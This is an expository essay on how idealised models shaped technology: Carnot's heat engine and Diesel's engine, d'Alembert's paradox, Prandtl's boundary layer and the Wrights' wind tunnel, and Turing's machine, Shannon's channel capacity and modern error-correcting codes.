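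It also follows that all ideal engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whatever substance they use. Carnot checked this against the measurements he had. He calculated the work done by 1,000 units of heat, each enough to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, when they fall by one degree near 78 °C. An engine using alcohol would raise 1.23 cubic metres of water by a metre, and one using steam would raise 1.21.

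### The wrong theory of heat

Carnot based his argument on the view, common in his time, that heat is a fluid called caloric, which cannot be created or destroyed. He compared an engine to a water wheel. In his account, caloric falls from a hot body to a cold one, as water falls from a height, and all of it reaches the cold body.

In the 1840s James Joule showed that friction generates heat in fixed proportion to the work spent. If work can turn into heat, an engine presumably turns some heat into work, and that heat never reaches the condenser. This invalidates Carnot's proof. The rival engine now takes in 100 units of heat, produces 30 units of work and passes on only 70 units of heat. The reversed engine takes 72 units of heat from the cold body, uses 28 units of work and delivers 100 units of heat to the hot body. The pair still has 2 units of work left over, but these come from the 2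 units of heat the cold body has lost, so no work has been created from nothing.

Thomson knew of Joule's results in 1849 but still kept Carnot's assumption, warning that the theory might need a new foundation. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius supplied one the next year. In *On the Moving Force of Heat* he kept Carnot's claim that an engine must pass heat from a warm body to a cold one, but dropped the claim that no heat is lost on the way. He replaced the ban on perpetual motion with the assumption that heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a warmer one. Thomson's version, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1851), was that no engine can produce work merely by cooling something below the temperature of everything around it. If one could, a ship could run by cooling the sea. The two coupled engines would produce work in this way, so the rival is impossible after all. Thomson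 remarked that Clausius had reasoned much as Carnot did, but from a contrary axiom.

The change did alter the calculated limit on efficiency. For a fall of one degree the two theories agree, because hardly any heat is converted to work. Over a longer fall, the caloric theory treats all the original heat as still present at every degree, so the limit is ln(T_h/T_c) instead of 1 − T_c/T_h. Between 160 and 40 °C, that gives 32 per cent instead of 28. Between 1,000 and 0 °C it gives 154 per cent, which would mean the engine produced more work than the heat it received.

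Carnot made this mistake in print. He estimated that a kilogram of coal, with 7,000 units of heat, could do at most 3,920 units of work, where one unit of work raises a cubic metre of water by a metre. In private notes that his family published decades later, he gave up caloric and calculated that each unit of work destroys 2.7 units of heat. At that rate, his maximum would have used up about 10,600 units of heat, about 50% more than the coal contained. He died in 1832, aged 36, without publishing a correction.

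### What the limit changed for engineers

Carnot concluded from his theory that an engine should take in heat at the highest possible temperature, give it out at the lowest, and let the gas cool by expanding. His theory explained why high-pressure engines used less coal, since steam at higher pressure is hotter. But Arthur Woolf and Richard Trevithick had already been building high-pressure engines for about twenty years, and hardly anyone read Carnot's book in its first decade. Cornish engineers made their improvements without it, guided from 1811 by a monthly report of how much water each mine's engine raised per bushel of coal.

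By 1849 Thomson could compare such figures with the ideal. For a boiler at 140 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, he calculated that the best reported result, from a Cornish engine tested in 1845, was 57.5 per cent of the work of a perfect engine. Good Cornish engines averaged about 25 per cent, and common Lancashire factory engines managed less than 9. Thomson was still using the caloric theory, and with the modern limit the best result rises to 68 per cent. Builders without the theory had therefore got more than halfway to the limit for their temperatures, so the larger gains had to come from a wider temperature range. Coal burns at over 1,000 °C, but the engines Carnot described used a fall of only 120 degrees.

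Inventors had built engines that ran on alcohol vapour, hoping to get more work from the same heat, but Carnot's theory ruled out this advantage. He preferred air for the highest temperatures, because steam that hot would need an enormously strong boiler. He suggested using the hot air afterwards to heat a steam boiler. Modern power stations that pair a gas turbine with a steam turbine work on this principle, and the best turn more than 60 per cent of the fuel's heat into electricity.

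Carnot ended by saying that safety, durability, size and cost often matter more than saving fuel, so he did not think engineers should pursue the limit at the expense of everything else. Trevithick's engines wasted heat by releasing their steam at 100 °C or more, but without a condenser they were small and cheap enough to pull coal wagons.

### Diesel tries to build the cycle

The German engineer Rudolf Diesel used Carnot's cycle as the design for an engine. According to EBSCO's *Rudolf Diesel*, he first tried to build an engine that used ammonia, but even small leaks endangered people working nearby. He turned to air, partly because its oxygen could burn the fuel inside the cylinder. Carnot had already noted this advantage, and that air compressed to a fourteenth of its volume becomes hot enough to light tinder.

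In an 1893 book, Diesel proposed compressing air to 250 atmospheres, which would heat it to 800 °C. He would then add fuel so gradually that, as it burned, the expanding air stayed at 800 °C. With the cold side at 20 °C, Carnot's limit on the efficiency of such an engine is 73 per cent.

However, an engine running on this cycle would do very little work for its size. If the air starts at atmospheric pressure, the average net pressure on the piston over a cycle is only about 2.6 atmospheres. The engine would have to be strong enough to withstand 250 atmospheres, and friction in such heavy parts would use up much of the work.

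Diesel gave up on burning the fuel at constant temperature and let combustion heat the gas well above the temperature it reached through compression. He settled for a peak pressure of around 35 atmospheres and cooled the cylinder with water, which carried away heat that the ideal engine would have kept. *First Diesel engine*, a page on a German motoring site, gives the efficiency of the engine he presented in 1897 as 27 per cent, twice that of a gas engine. From its listed size, speed and power, the average useful pressure on the piston works out at 5.3 atmospheres, twice what was expected from the Carnot design, with about a seventh of that design's peak pressure.

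*Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* (Scientific American, 1969) describes Diesel as having failed to reach Carnot's ideal with an engine that went on to power most heavy transport. He kept the high compression, which follows Carnot's rules by raising the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and giving the gas more room to cool by expanding. But Carnot's cycle itself was a poor design for an engine that had to overcome its own friction.

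### An engine that has to deliver power

In 1975 two physicists in Canada, F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn, asked how efficient an engine would be if it ran fast enough to give as much power as possible. They kept Carnot's ideal engine but let heat reach it only through imperfect heat exchangers. *Light and thermodynamics* (2021) gives a version with a steady flow of heat. Let the working gas take in heat at T₁, a little below T_h, and give it out at T₂, a little above T_c. The flows of heat per second are

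q_h = K(T_h − T₁) and q_c = K(T₂ − T_c)

where K measures how easily heat passes through the exchangers. The inner engine is ideal, so q_h/T₁ = q_c/T₂. If r stands for T₂/T₁, these equations give the power as

q_h − q_c = ½K(1 − r)(T_h − T_c/r)

If T₁ equals T_h, the engine has Carnot's efficiency but no heat flows. If T₁ equals T₂, plenty of heat flows but none of it becomes work. The power is greatest in between, at r = √(T_c/T_h), and the efficiency there is

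1 − √(T_c/T_h)

For 160 and 40 °C this is about 15 per cent, a little over half of Carnot's figure, with the gas working between about 128 and 68 °C. The efficiency doesn't depend on K, so better exchangers give more power but the same efficiency. *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (2014) points out that the French physicist Jacques Yvon had found a formula of the same form twenty years earlier.

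Curzon and Ahlborn compared their formula with three power stations:

| Power station | Hot and cold temperatures | Carnot limit | Curzon–Ahlborn | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Thurrock, England (coal) | 565 and 25 °C | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| CANDU, Canada (nuclear) | 300 and 25 °C | 48% | 28% | 30% |
| Larderello, Italy (geothermal) | 250 and 80 °C | 32% | 17.5% | 16% |

The formula matches the real efficiencies much better than Carnot's limit does, but the nuclear station was more efficient than the formula predicts, so the formula can't be a limit on real plants. Few operators want the greatest possible power regardless of how much fuel it takes. In the example above, running the engine at a little under three-quarters of its maximum power raises its efficiency from 15 to 22 per cent.

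The formula is not a general limit, even at maximum power. Apertet, Ouerdane and colleagues (2016) argue in *True nature of the Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency* that it belongs to one particular class of engines, and *Endoreversible Otto engines at maximal power* (2020) finds that an engine with light as its working substance is more efficient than the formula predicts. *The Thermodynamics Governing 'Endoreversible' Engines* objects that the formula has nothing to do with speed. If an ideal engine runs between two equal blocks, one hot and one cold, until they reach the same temperature, the fraction of the hot block's heat it turns into work is the one the formula gives, however long it takes.

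Carnot's limit holds however an engine is built or run, because friction, leaks and haste can only make the engine less efficient than his ideal. Curzon and Ahlborn added back the loss from haste. Their estimate is usually closer to the efficiency of real engines, but it depends on how heat flows into the engine and on what the operator is trying to maximize.

Carnot's ideal engine therefore explains the real steam engines, though it came after them. Nobody can build it, just as nobody can quite reach the limit that Claude Shannon later found for sending messages over a noisy line. But it set an upper limit on the efficiency of engines that nobody had yet invented, and it showed that temperature was the variable to work on. Newcomen, Watt and the Cornish engineers had made their engines about ten times as efficient without knowing either.

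## Fluids without viscosity, and wings that flew before the theory

Viscosity is a fluid's internal friction, the resistance between layers as they slide past each other. Honey has a lot of it, and water and air have very little. Eighteenth-century mathematicians had no clear notion of viscosity and calculated with what we now call an ideal fluid, which has a constant density and can press on a surface but can't rub against it. A body moving steadily through an ideal fluid meets no drag at all, even though leaving out the viscosity of air seems as harmless as leaving out the air itself when a steel ball falls 20 m.

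Several people found this result before anyone accepted it. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) begins with Euler's 1745 commentary on Robins's gunnery. Euler followed a thin stream of fluid round a body and added up the forces needed to bend the stream. If the stream ends with its original speed and direction, the total is zero. He thought this might be true of a subtle ether between the planets but not of water or air, so he stopped adding partway round the body. In 1766 Jean-Charles Borda argued from energy instead, imagining a falling weight that pulls a body through still fluid at a steady speed. The fluid's kinetic energy stays constant and no energy is lost to friction, so the weight can't be doing any work and must be zero. Borda concluded that the conservation of energy didn't apply to the problem.

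Jean le Rond d'Alembert had also avoided the result at first, by assuming that the fluid flowed differently at the front and the back. In 1768 he gave up and published it as a "singular paradox", which he left to future mathematicians.

### Why the drag on a cylinder cancels

A long cylinder standing across the wind shows how the cancellation works. Let the wind have speed U, and let θ be the angle round the surface from the point that faces the wind. The fluid has to pass round the cylinder without entering it. If no part of the fluid spins and none circulates round the cylinder, its speed at the surface is

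v = 2U sin θ

The fluid is at rest at the very front, moves at twice the wind speed at the sides and comes to rest again at the very back. By Bernoulli's law, p + ½ρv² has the same value everywhere in such a flow, where p is the pressure and ρ the density. The pressure at the surface therefore differs from the pressure far away by

½ρU²(1 − 4 sin²θ)

At the front the pressure is +½ρU², which pushes the cylinder downwind, and at the sides it is −(3/2)ρU². The pressure depends on the sine of the angle from the front, and an angle has the same sine as 180 degrees minus that angle. The pressure at the back is therefore also +½ρU², and the forces on the front and back halves cancel. The drag is zero for any speed, density or radius, but a real flagpole 10 cm thick in a 20 m/s wind experiences about 29 newtons of drag per metre of height.

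Grimberg and colleagues argue that experience of real fluids held the mathematicians back by giving Euler and Borda a reason to reject sound calculations. This supports studying an ideal case on its own terms. But accepting the paradox did not tell d'Alembert what was missing. In 1846, Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant became the first to attribute the discrepancy to friction within the fluid. By then Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had independently added viscosity to Euler's equations of motion, but nobody could solve the new equations for the flow round a pole or a ship.

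People who needed to know the force of a fluid on a surface measured it. Newton had offered a rule that treated the fluid as particles hitting the surface like hail, which made the force on a tilted plate proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At 5 degrees, that is less than one per cent of the force on a plate facing the wind. The French officer Duchemin proposed 2 sin a/(1 + sin²a) for an angle a, which gives 17 per cent. For the plate facing the wind, engineers used a coefficient of 0.005, credited to John Smeaton, who had wanted it for designing windmills. They multiplied it by the area in square feet and the square of the wind speed in miles per hour to get the force in pounds. Hydrodynamics, the mathematical theory, and hydraulics, the engineers' collection of measured rules, became so separate that a German encyclopaedia of mathematics assigned them to different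 authors.

### Prandtl's thin layer

Ludwig Prandtl, a 29-year-old engineering professor, explained the missing drag in a ten-minute talk in Heidelberg in August 1904. The published version, *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity* (Prandtl, 1904), assumes that fluid touching a solid surface sticks to it. The speed therefore has to rise from zero at the surface to nearly its full value a short distance away, however small the viscosity. Within this boundary layer, the speed changes so sharply that even a slight viscosity has a large effect. Outside it, the fluid behaves almost like an ideal one.

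This let Prandtl simplify the equations without dropping viscosity. Let x be distance along the surface and y distance away from it, with u and w the speeds in those two directions. In a steady flow across a thin layer,

u ∂u/∂x + w ∂u/∂y = −(1/ρ) dp/dx + ν ∂²u/∂y²

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid as it moves along. The right side combines the effect of pressure, which the ideal flow outside determines, with the effect of friction, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density. An engineer can solve this equation step by step in the direction of the flow, but must solve Navier's equations everywhere at once.

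The equation also gives the thickness of the layer. Along a plate of length L, the acceleration is roughly U²/L. If the thickness is δ, the friction term is roughly νU/δ². The two are comparable inside the layer, so

δ ≈ √(νL/U)

For air, ν is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, so at 50 m/s over one metre, δ is 0.55 mm. The air reaches 99 per cent of its full speed about 5δ, or 2.7 mm, from the plate. These figures assume smooth flow, but at this speed the layer may well become turbulent before the end of the metre, and could then grow to nearly 2 cm.

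Prandtl calculated that the friction drag on a thin plate lying along the flow is proportional to the square root of the viscosity. His student Heinrich Blasius improved the numerical factor in 1908. His result gives a drag of about 2 newtons on a plate one metre square in smooth flow at 50 m/s. The drag on the same plate facing the wind would be about 1,800 newtons.

Friction in the layer causes much of this larger drag indirectly. On a cylinder, the pressure falls from the front to the sides and rises again towards the back. The outer air has picked up enough speed at the sides to carry it into the higher pressure, but the air in the boundary layer has lost some of its speed to friction. It stops before it reaches the back, and the flow leaves the surface, which engineers call separation. This creates a broad, churning wake behind the cylinder, where the pressure is too low to balance the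 high pressure on the front.

Prandtl tested the explanation in a water tank 1.5 m long, using a paddle wheel to drive the flow and shiny flakes of iron ore to make it visible. He sucked a little water through a slit down one side of a cylinder, which removed the boundary layer there. On that side the flow then followed the surface as far as the slit instead of separating. This is stronger evidence than a photograph of a wake, because he removed the supposed cause and the effect disappeared.

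The idea spread slowly. The aerodynamicist John D. Anderson, writing in Physics Today (2005), notes that Horace Lamb's *Hydrodynamics*, a standard textbook, gave it one paragraph in 1924. Aircraft designers did not begin using it to predict friction drag until the late 1920s.

### A limit that behaves differently at zero

As the air around a falling steel ball gets thinner, the error from ignoring air resistance shrinks roughly in proportion, reaching zero in a vacuum. Drag on a cylinder does not vanish this way as viscosity falls. For a 10 cm pole, the drag coefficient stays close to 1 from walking pace up to nearly 30 m/s. Raising the speed across that range has the same effect on the coefficient as making the air about twenty times less viscous. At still higher speeds the coefficient drops to about a third, because the boundary layer turns turbulent and separates later, but no experiment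 has shown it approaching zero, the value the ideal solution gives when viscosity is exactly zero.

Zero viscosity is therefore a singular limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* illustrates the idea with the equation

εx² + x − 9 = 0

For ε = 0.01 the solutions are about 8.3 and −108. For ε = 0.001 they are about 8.9 and −1,009. As ε shrinks towards zero, one solution approaches 9 and the other decreases without limit. When ε is zero, the second solution does not exist. Viscosity plays a similar role in the equations of flow, because it multiplies the term with the highest derivative. Without that term, the equations can satisfy the condition that no fluid passes through a wall, but not also the condition that the fluid at the wall is stationary.

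"The flow of a fluid without viscosity" could therefore mean two different flows. One is d'Alembert's, which has no wake. Prandtl found the other by letting the viscosity shrink in his own theory. The separated layer got thinner, but the rest of the flow, including the wake, stayed the same. Only Prandtl's flow resembles that of water past a post.

The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks such limits are a reason not to treat all idealisation as Galilean. In *Idealization and modeling* (2008), he discusses gas in a tube that gets a sudden push at one end. Molecules crowd together in a thin region called a shock. If a physicist treats the gas as continuous, the shock shrinks to a surface without thickness, where the ordinary equations fail. Simple rules connect the two sides of this surface and control the whole flow. Batterman argues that the continuous model explains the shock better than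 a record of every molecule would, because it isolates what many different gases have in common. He concludes that removing some idealisations would mean losing the explanation.

Batterman mentions the boundary layer only in a footnote, but his argument partly fits it. A complete simulation of one pole in one wind would give the drag on that pole, but Prandtl's division into layer and outer flow also explains why a bridge pier in water has a similar wake, although water and air have different viscosities. Still, Prandtl reached this explanation by putting viscosity back in the one place where it matters, which is a kind of de-idealisation. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, agrees that a limit can be indispensable to an explanation, even a singular one, but denies that this makes the limit physically real, because the new behaviour already appears before the limit is reached. The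 cylinder supports him, since real water, with its ordinary viscosity, forms the wake.

For an engineer, the lesson is more direct. The small size of an omitted factor is no guarantee that its effect is small.

### The Wrights' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, designed their first gliders from the engineers' tables. They calculated lift as

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the wind speed, k is Smeaton's 0.005 and C compares the lift of a curved wing with the force on a flat plate facing the wind. They took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made many glides before a crash killed him in 1896. According to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated.

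To find the error, the Wright brothers first mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel lying on its side, so that the wind would push them in opposite directions. By Lilienthal's figures the two forces should have balanced, but the wheel turned. Something was wrong, but the test didn't show what. That autumn they built a long box with a glass cover and blew air through it with a fan.

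In an October 1901 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), Wilbur described the balance he had put inside. The wind's lift on a small test wing pulled against its force on a flat plate, and the angle at which the arms settled gave the ratio of the two forces. Changes in wind speed affected both equally and so cancelled out, as the effect of rolling had in Galileo's ratios. He thought the first readings might be wrong by ten per cent, and planned a better instrument.

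The measurements showed that Lilienthal's tables were mostly not to blame. Wilbur wrote that they were "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had supposed. The balance couldn't test Smeaton's number, because it measured everything relative to the flat plate. But when Wilbur combined his new ratios with k = 0.0033, the results agreed well with what the brothers had observed in their glider flights at Kitty Hawk. The modern value is close to 0.0033, and the figure engineers had used for well over a century was about 50 per cent too high.

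Replacing 0.005 with 0.0033 reduces the calculated lift to two-thirds of the original figure, but the glider had produced only one-third. Wilbur's readings suggest that the wings' proportions explain much of the remaining gap. A square plate at a small angle gave little more than half the lift it gave with end plates, which stopped air from slipping round the sides. The 1901 glider's wings were only about three times as long as they were wide, whereas Lilienthal had measured a much more slender shape. His table was therefore roughly right for his own wing but predicted too much lift for the Wrights'.

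The brothers ran hundreds of trials of different wing shapes, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, and gave their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights in a powered aeroplane, the longest lasting 59 seconds. With Smeaton's number, they would have calculated a wing about a third too small for the weight it had to lift. They did work out a theory of propellers, treating them as wings moving in a circle, but took its lift figures from the tunnel. Prandtl gave his talk eight months after those flights.

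### Getting lift from the ideal fluid

The mathematical theory of lift began with the same assumption of a fluid without viscosity that had failed to predict drag. Wilhelm Kutta in Germany calculated the lift on one kind of curved wing in 1902, though there is no sign that the Wrights used his work. Nikolai Joukowski in Russia published a general formula for lift in 1906.

The cylinder again shows where the lift comes from. Suppose that, besides flowing past, the fluid circulates round the cylinder. The circulation Γ is the average speed of this extra flow along a closed path, times the length of the path. At the surface of a cylinder of radius R, the extra speed is Γ/2πR. If it adds to the wind over the top and opposes it underneath, the speed over the top becomes

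v = 2U sin θ + Γ/2πR

The same formula gives the speed underneath, where sin θ is negative. By Bernoulli's law the faster air above has a lower pressure, so the cylinder feels an upward force. To find it, one squares v and adds up the vertical part of the pressure round the surface. The squares of the two separate terms cancel between top and bottom, and their product leaves

lift per metre = ρUΓ

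The pressures on the front and back still match, so the drag is still zero. The Kutta–Joukowski theorem extends this formula to a long wing of any cross-section.

However, the ideal theory allows any value of Γ, including zero, so by itself it can't predict the lift of any wing. The extra condition comes from real flow. For most values of Γ, the ideal fluid would have to whip round the sharp rear edge of the wing at infinite speed. Real air can't do that, because its boundary layer separates at the edge. Kutta and Joukowski therefore chose the one circulation for which the air leaves the rear edge smoothly. For a thin flat wing of width c at an angle α to the wind, it is πcU sin α, which gives

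lift per metre = πρcU² sin α

The formula gives a lift of about 820 newtons per metre of length for a wing one metre wide, at 50 m/s and an angle of 5 degrees. At small angles, measured values for good wing sections are usually within about ten per cent of the formula. At around 15 degrees, the boundary layer separates from the upper surface and the lift drops sharply, while the lift given by the formula keeps rising.

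Viscosity doesn't appear in the formula, but a wing can't fly without it. In an ideal fluid that starts at rest, the circulation around a wing would stay at zero. When a real wing starts to move, air separates at the rear edge and rolls up into a vortex, which the wing leaves behind. An equal and opposite circulation remains around the wing.

During the First World War, Prandtl extended the theory to wings of finite length, which shed vortices from their tips. For a wing of the best outline, his theory gives the lift at a given angle as 1/(1 + 2/A) times that of an infinitely long wing, where A is the wing's length divided by its average width. This is 62 per cent for a wing with the proportions of the Wrights' 1901 glider and 76 per cent for one like the 1902 glider. The theory also accounts for one kind of drag, which arises because making the trailing vortices takes energy. Anderson says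 designers still commonly use it.

The ideal-fluid model was therefore useless for predicting the drag on a pole or the friction on a wing, and d'Alembert's answer of zero drag gave designers no basis for a small correction. For lift, the model needed only one number from outside the theory, the circulation, and then it replaced a great deal of measuring. It also gave Prandtl the outer pressures he needed to calculate the boundary layer, but it could not show that a thin layer at the wall would matter so much. The Wrights did not need to know the circulation or understand the boundary layer, because the air in their tunnel already stuck to the test wings and left their rear edges smoothly.

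## Turing and Shannon: unlimited computing and error-free communication

Galileo, Carnot and d'Alembert simplified their problems by leaving out physical effects such as drag, heat leaks and viscosity. Alan Turing, a 23-year-old Cambridge mathematician, left out the limits on paper and time. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary machine that could go on calculating for ever. He wanted to answer a question in logic posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert: is there a mechanical procedure that can determine, for any formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula has a proof?

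To show that no such procedure exists, Turing had to define what counts as a procedure, whereas showing that one exists would only require producing it. He began with a clerk calculating on squared paper, who can take in only a few squares at a glance, has a limited number of distinguishable states of mind and changes one symbol at a time. Turing's machine has a fixed, finite number of states and a tape divided into squares, and it reads one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine its next step, in which it can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state.

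Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately, and needs four states:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

More complicated machines need the blank squares between the digits for rough notes. The tape never runs out, the machine never makes a mistake, and it may take any number of steps.

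Replacing each symbol in a table like this with a digit turns the table into a whole number, in this case one with 47 digits. Turing then designed a universal machine, which reads the coded table of any other machine from its own tape and prints whatever that machine would print.

### A question no machine can settle

Some machines print digits for ever, and others print a few and then get stuck. Turing proved that no machine can always determine which kind another machine is. Suppose one could, and call it D. The proof uses D to build an impossible machine, H:

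1. H goes through the whole numbers in order and uses D to pick out those that describe machines that print for ever.
2. H writes down the first digit printed by the first such machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on.
3. Each of these tasks takes a finite number of steps and there is always another machine to come, so H itself prints for ever.
4. H must therefore come to its own number. If it is the thousandth machine on the list, H has to find its own thousandth digit. But its only instruction for finding that digit is to find its own thousandth digit, so it gets stuck.

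H would have to print for ever and also get stuck, so D can't exist. Turing next showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. Finally, he translated each machine into a logical formula that has a proof if and only if the machine prints a 0. Hilbert's procedure could therefore determine which machines ever print a 0, so it can't exist. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier, using a different definition of computability that Turing showed was equivalent to his own.

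The unlimited tape makes this result stronger, because if a machine with unlimited paper and time cannot answer a question, no real computer can either. But a problem that Turing's machine can solve may still take a real computer longer than the age of the universe. In the 1960s, theorists began to account for limited time by counting the steps a calculation needs.

Finite memory does change the answer in principle. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so an observer who waited long enough could always tell whether it would go on printing. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, which is too many to wait through. The infinite-tape model is therefore a better guide than the finite-memory model for a programmer who wants to know whether a program will ever finish.

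### Did the first computers depend on Turing's paper?

Engineers designed general-purpose calculating machines without Turing's theory. In the 1830s Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, which would have read its instructions from punched cards, but he never completed it. Konrad Zuse, a German civil engineer who thought long calculations were beneath a human being, began sketching machines in 1934. *The Stored-Program Universal Computer* (Copeland and Sommaruga, 2015) credits him with the first working program-controlled general-purpose digital computer, the Z3 of 1941. It read its instructions from punched cine film. On a similar machine at Harvard, operators sometimes repeated a series of instructions by gluing the ends of the tape together.

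A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same rewritable memory as its data, so it can jump back to an earlier instruction. The mathematician John von Neumann described such a machine in a 1945 report on a planned computer called EDVAC. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (Communications of the ACM, 2014) that the report inspired all the first modern computers, including Turing's own design. The first machines based on the report had one or two thousand vacuum tubes and could handle more complicated problems than EDVAC's predecessor, ENIAC, which had almost 18,000.

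Jack Copeland argues in *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost, 2013) that von Neumann worked out how to build the machine electronically but the basic idea was Turing's. The resemblance is clear, since the universal machine's tape holds both its instructions and its working. Von Neumann also praised Turing's paper in lectures in the late 1940s. The evidence from before the war is thinner. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges notes in *Turing Sources* that von Neumann didn't mention the paper when he wrote Turing a reference in 1937, although a colleague's letter suggests that he knew of Turing machines by 1939.

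Haigh thinks the EDVAC report would have been the same without Turing's paper, except perhaps for the report's notation, which came from two researchers who had cited Turing. He objects that Turing's machine takes its instructions from a tape and has no internal memory to write to. The machine can write on the tape, so this objection is about how the memory is organised, but that mattered to builders. A machine moving along a tape one square at a time would be impractically slow, whereas EDVAC's memory had numbered locations.

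Three lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945, probably in the second half of the year, show that he knew the theory well. Haigh and Mark Priestley described the typescript in Communications of the ACM in 2020. In it, von Neumann explained the universal machine clearly and called the idea "simple and neat". He also said that the comparison with a real computer breaks down because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Yet he didn't mention Turing's machine in his 1945 and 1946 papers on computer design, or in his requests for money to build computers. This omission doesn't prove that the theory had no influence on his designs, because the EDVAC report cites only one publication. Still, nobody has found a feature of the design that he could have taken only from Turing. The theory may have given him confidence that a simple machine could be universal, but Babbage and Zuse had been confident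 enough without it.

### How fast can a noisy line carry a message?

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, started from a practical problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) asked how fast a noisy line could carry information if the sender and receiver could use any code, however long.

Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits (0s and 1s) a second, and noise flips one in a hundred at random. It might seem that 990 digits a second get through, but the receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong. If the noise flipped half the digits, 500 would still be right by chance, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Shannon instead subtracted the information needed to correct the errors. If each digit is wrong with probability p, this is

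H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per digit, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. For p = 0.01 it comes to 0.081, so the line's capacity is 919 bits a second.

The obvious way to reduce errors is to send each digit several times and have the receiver take a majority vote. With three copies, only about 3 digits in 10,000 are wrong, but the line carries just 333 bits a second. With five, about one in 100,000 is wrong and the rate is 200. Adding more copies pushes both the errors and the rate toward zero. Shannon proved that other codes can make errors as rare as anyone wants at any rate below 919 bits a second, but that no code can do so above 919.

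His proof relies on choosing the code at random. Let the sender represent each message by a codeword of n digits, and let R be the number of bits of message per digit. There are then 2^(nR) codewords, and a coin toss decides every digit of each one. For a long codeword, the noise almost always flips a fraction of the digits close to p. There are about 2^(nH(p)) ways to do this, so for any received string there are about that many strings the sender could plausibly have sent. Since there are 2ⁿ possible strings altogether, the average number of wrong codewords among the plausible ones is about

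2^(nR) × 2^(nH(p)) / 2ⁿ = 2^(−n(1 − H(p) − R))

If R is less than 1 − H(p), this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the only plausible codeword left is the right one. The number is an average over all random codes, so at least one code must be at least that good, and nearly all come close.

But none of these codes is usable. With 1,000-digit codewords and half a bit of message per digit, the code has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, codewords, and the receiver would have to compare each incoming string with all of them. The list could not be stored, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shannon called his method of proof "generally impractical" as a way of finding codes. He added that nobody had described a series of codes that approached the ideal, except in trivial and limiting cases.

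He did give one example that reaches it exactly, using a code by his colleague Richard Hamming. The noise in this example affects digits in blocks of seven, and either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one digit, with all eight outcomes equally likely. It takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify the outcome, so a block can carry at most 7 − 3 = 4 bits. Hamming's code puts the message in digits 3, 5, 6 and 7. The sender chooses the other three so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

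- digits 4, 5, 6 and 7
- digits 2, 3, 6 and 7
- digits 1, 3, 5 and 7

The receiver checks the groups in that order and writes 1 for each that has become odd and 0 for each that is still even. The resulting binary number is the position of the wrong digit. If digit 6 is wrong, the checks give 110, which is 6 in binary. Shannon admitted that the noise in this example was "somewhat unrealistic".

In the October 1948 instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he extended the theory to signals that vary continuously, like the voltage on a telephone line. For a line that carries a range of frequencies W, with signal power S and noise power N, the capacity is

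C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

If the range is 3,000 Hz and the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise, this is 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 30,000 bits a second. Doubling the signal power would add only about 3,000 more. In 1962 a commercial modem sent 300 bits a second over a telephone line, and by 1994 modems could send 28,800.

### Finding codes that a receiver can decode

Engineers measure a code's distance from the limit as the extra signal power it needs, in decibels. One decibel is a factor of 1.26 in power.

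Robert Gallager found a promising kind of code in his doctoral research at MIT, which he finished in 1960. His codewords can be thousands of digits long, but each check, like those in Hamming's code, covers only a few digits. The receiver starts with an estimate of how likely each digit is to be a 1. It uses each check to revise the estimates for the digits in that check, and repeats this until the estimates settle. It doesn't have to search a list of codewords, and the work per round grows only in proportion to the length of the codeword. Even so, the computers of the time could barely test the codes at useful lengths, and most researchers ignored them for about thirty years.

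Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes in 1993. A turbo encoder calculates one set of check digits from the message and another from a shuffled copy of it. The receiver has a decoder for each set, and the two decoders exchange estimates over many rounds. The code came within about 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, so it needed about 17 per cent more power than the minimum. Some specialists at first thought there must be a mistake. Berrou and Glavieux later said the invention came from intuition and experiment, not from applying an existing theory.

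The success of turbo codes made researchers look again at Gallager's codes. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and three colleagues designed one of these codes that would come within 0.0045 decibels of the limit if its codewords were infinitely long. In simulations with codewords of ten million digits, they came within 0.04 decibels, which means they used about one per cent more power than the minimum. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, the first explicitly constructed codes proven to reach capacity with a practical decoder on a large class of channels. 5G mobile networks use polar codes for control signals and Gallager's codes for data.

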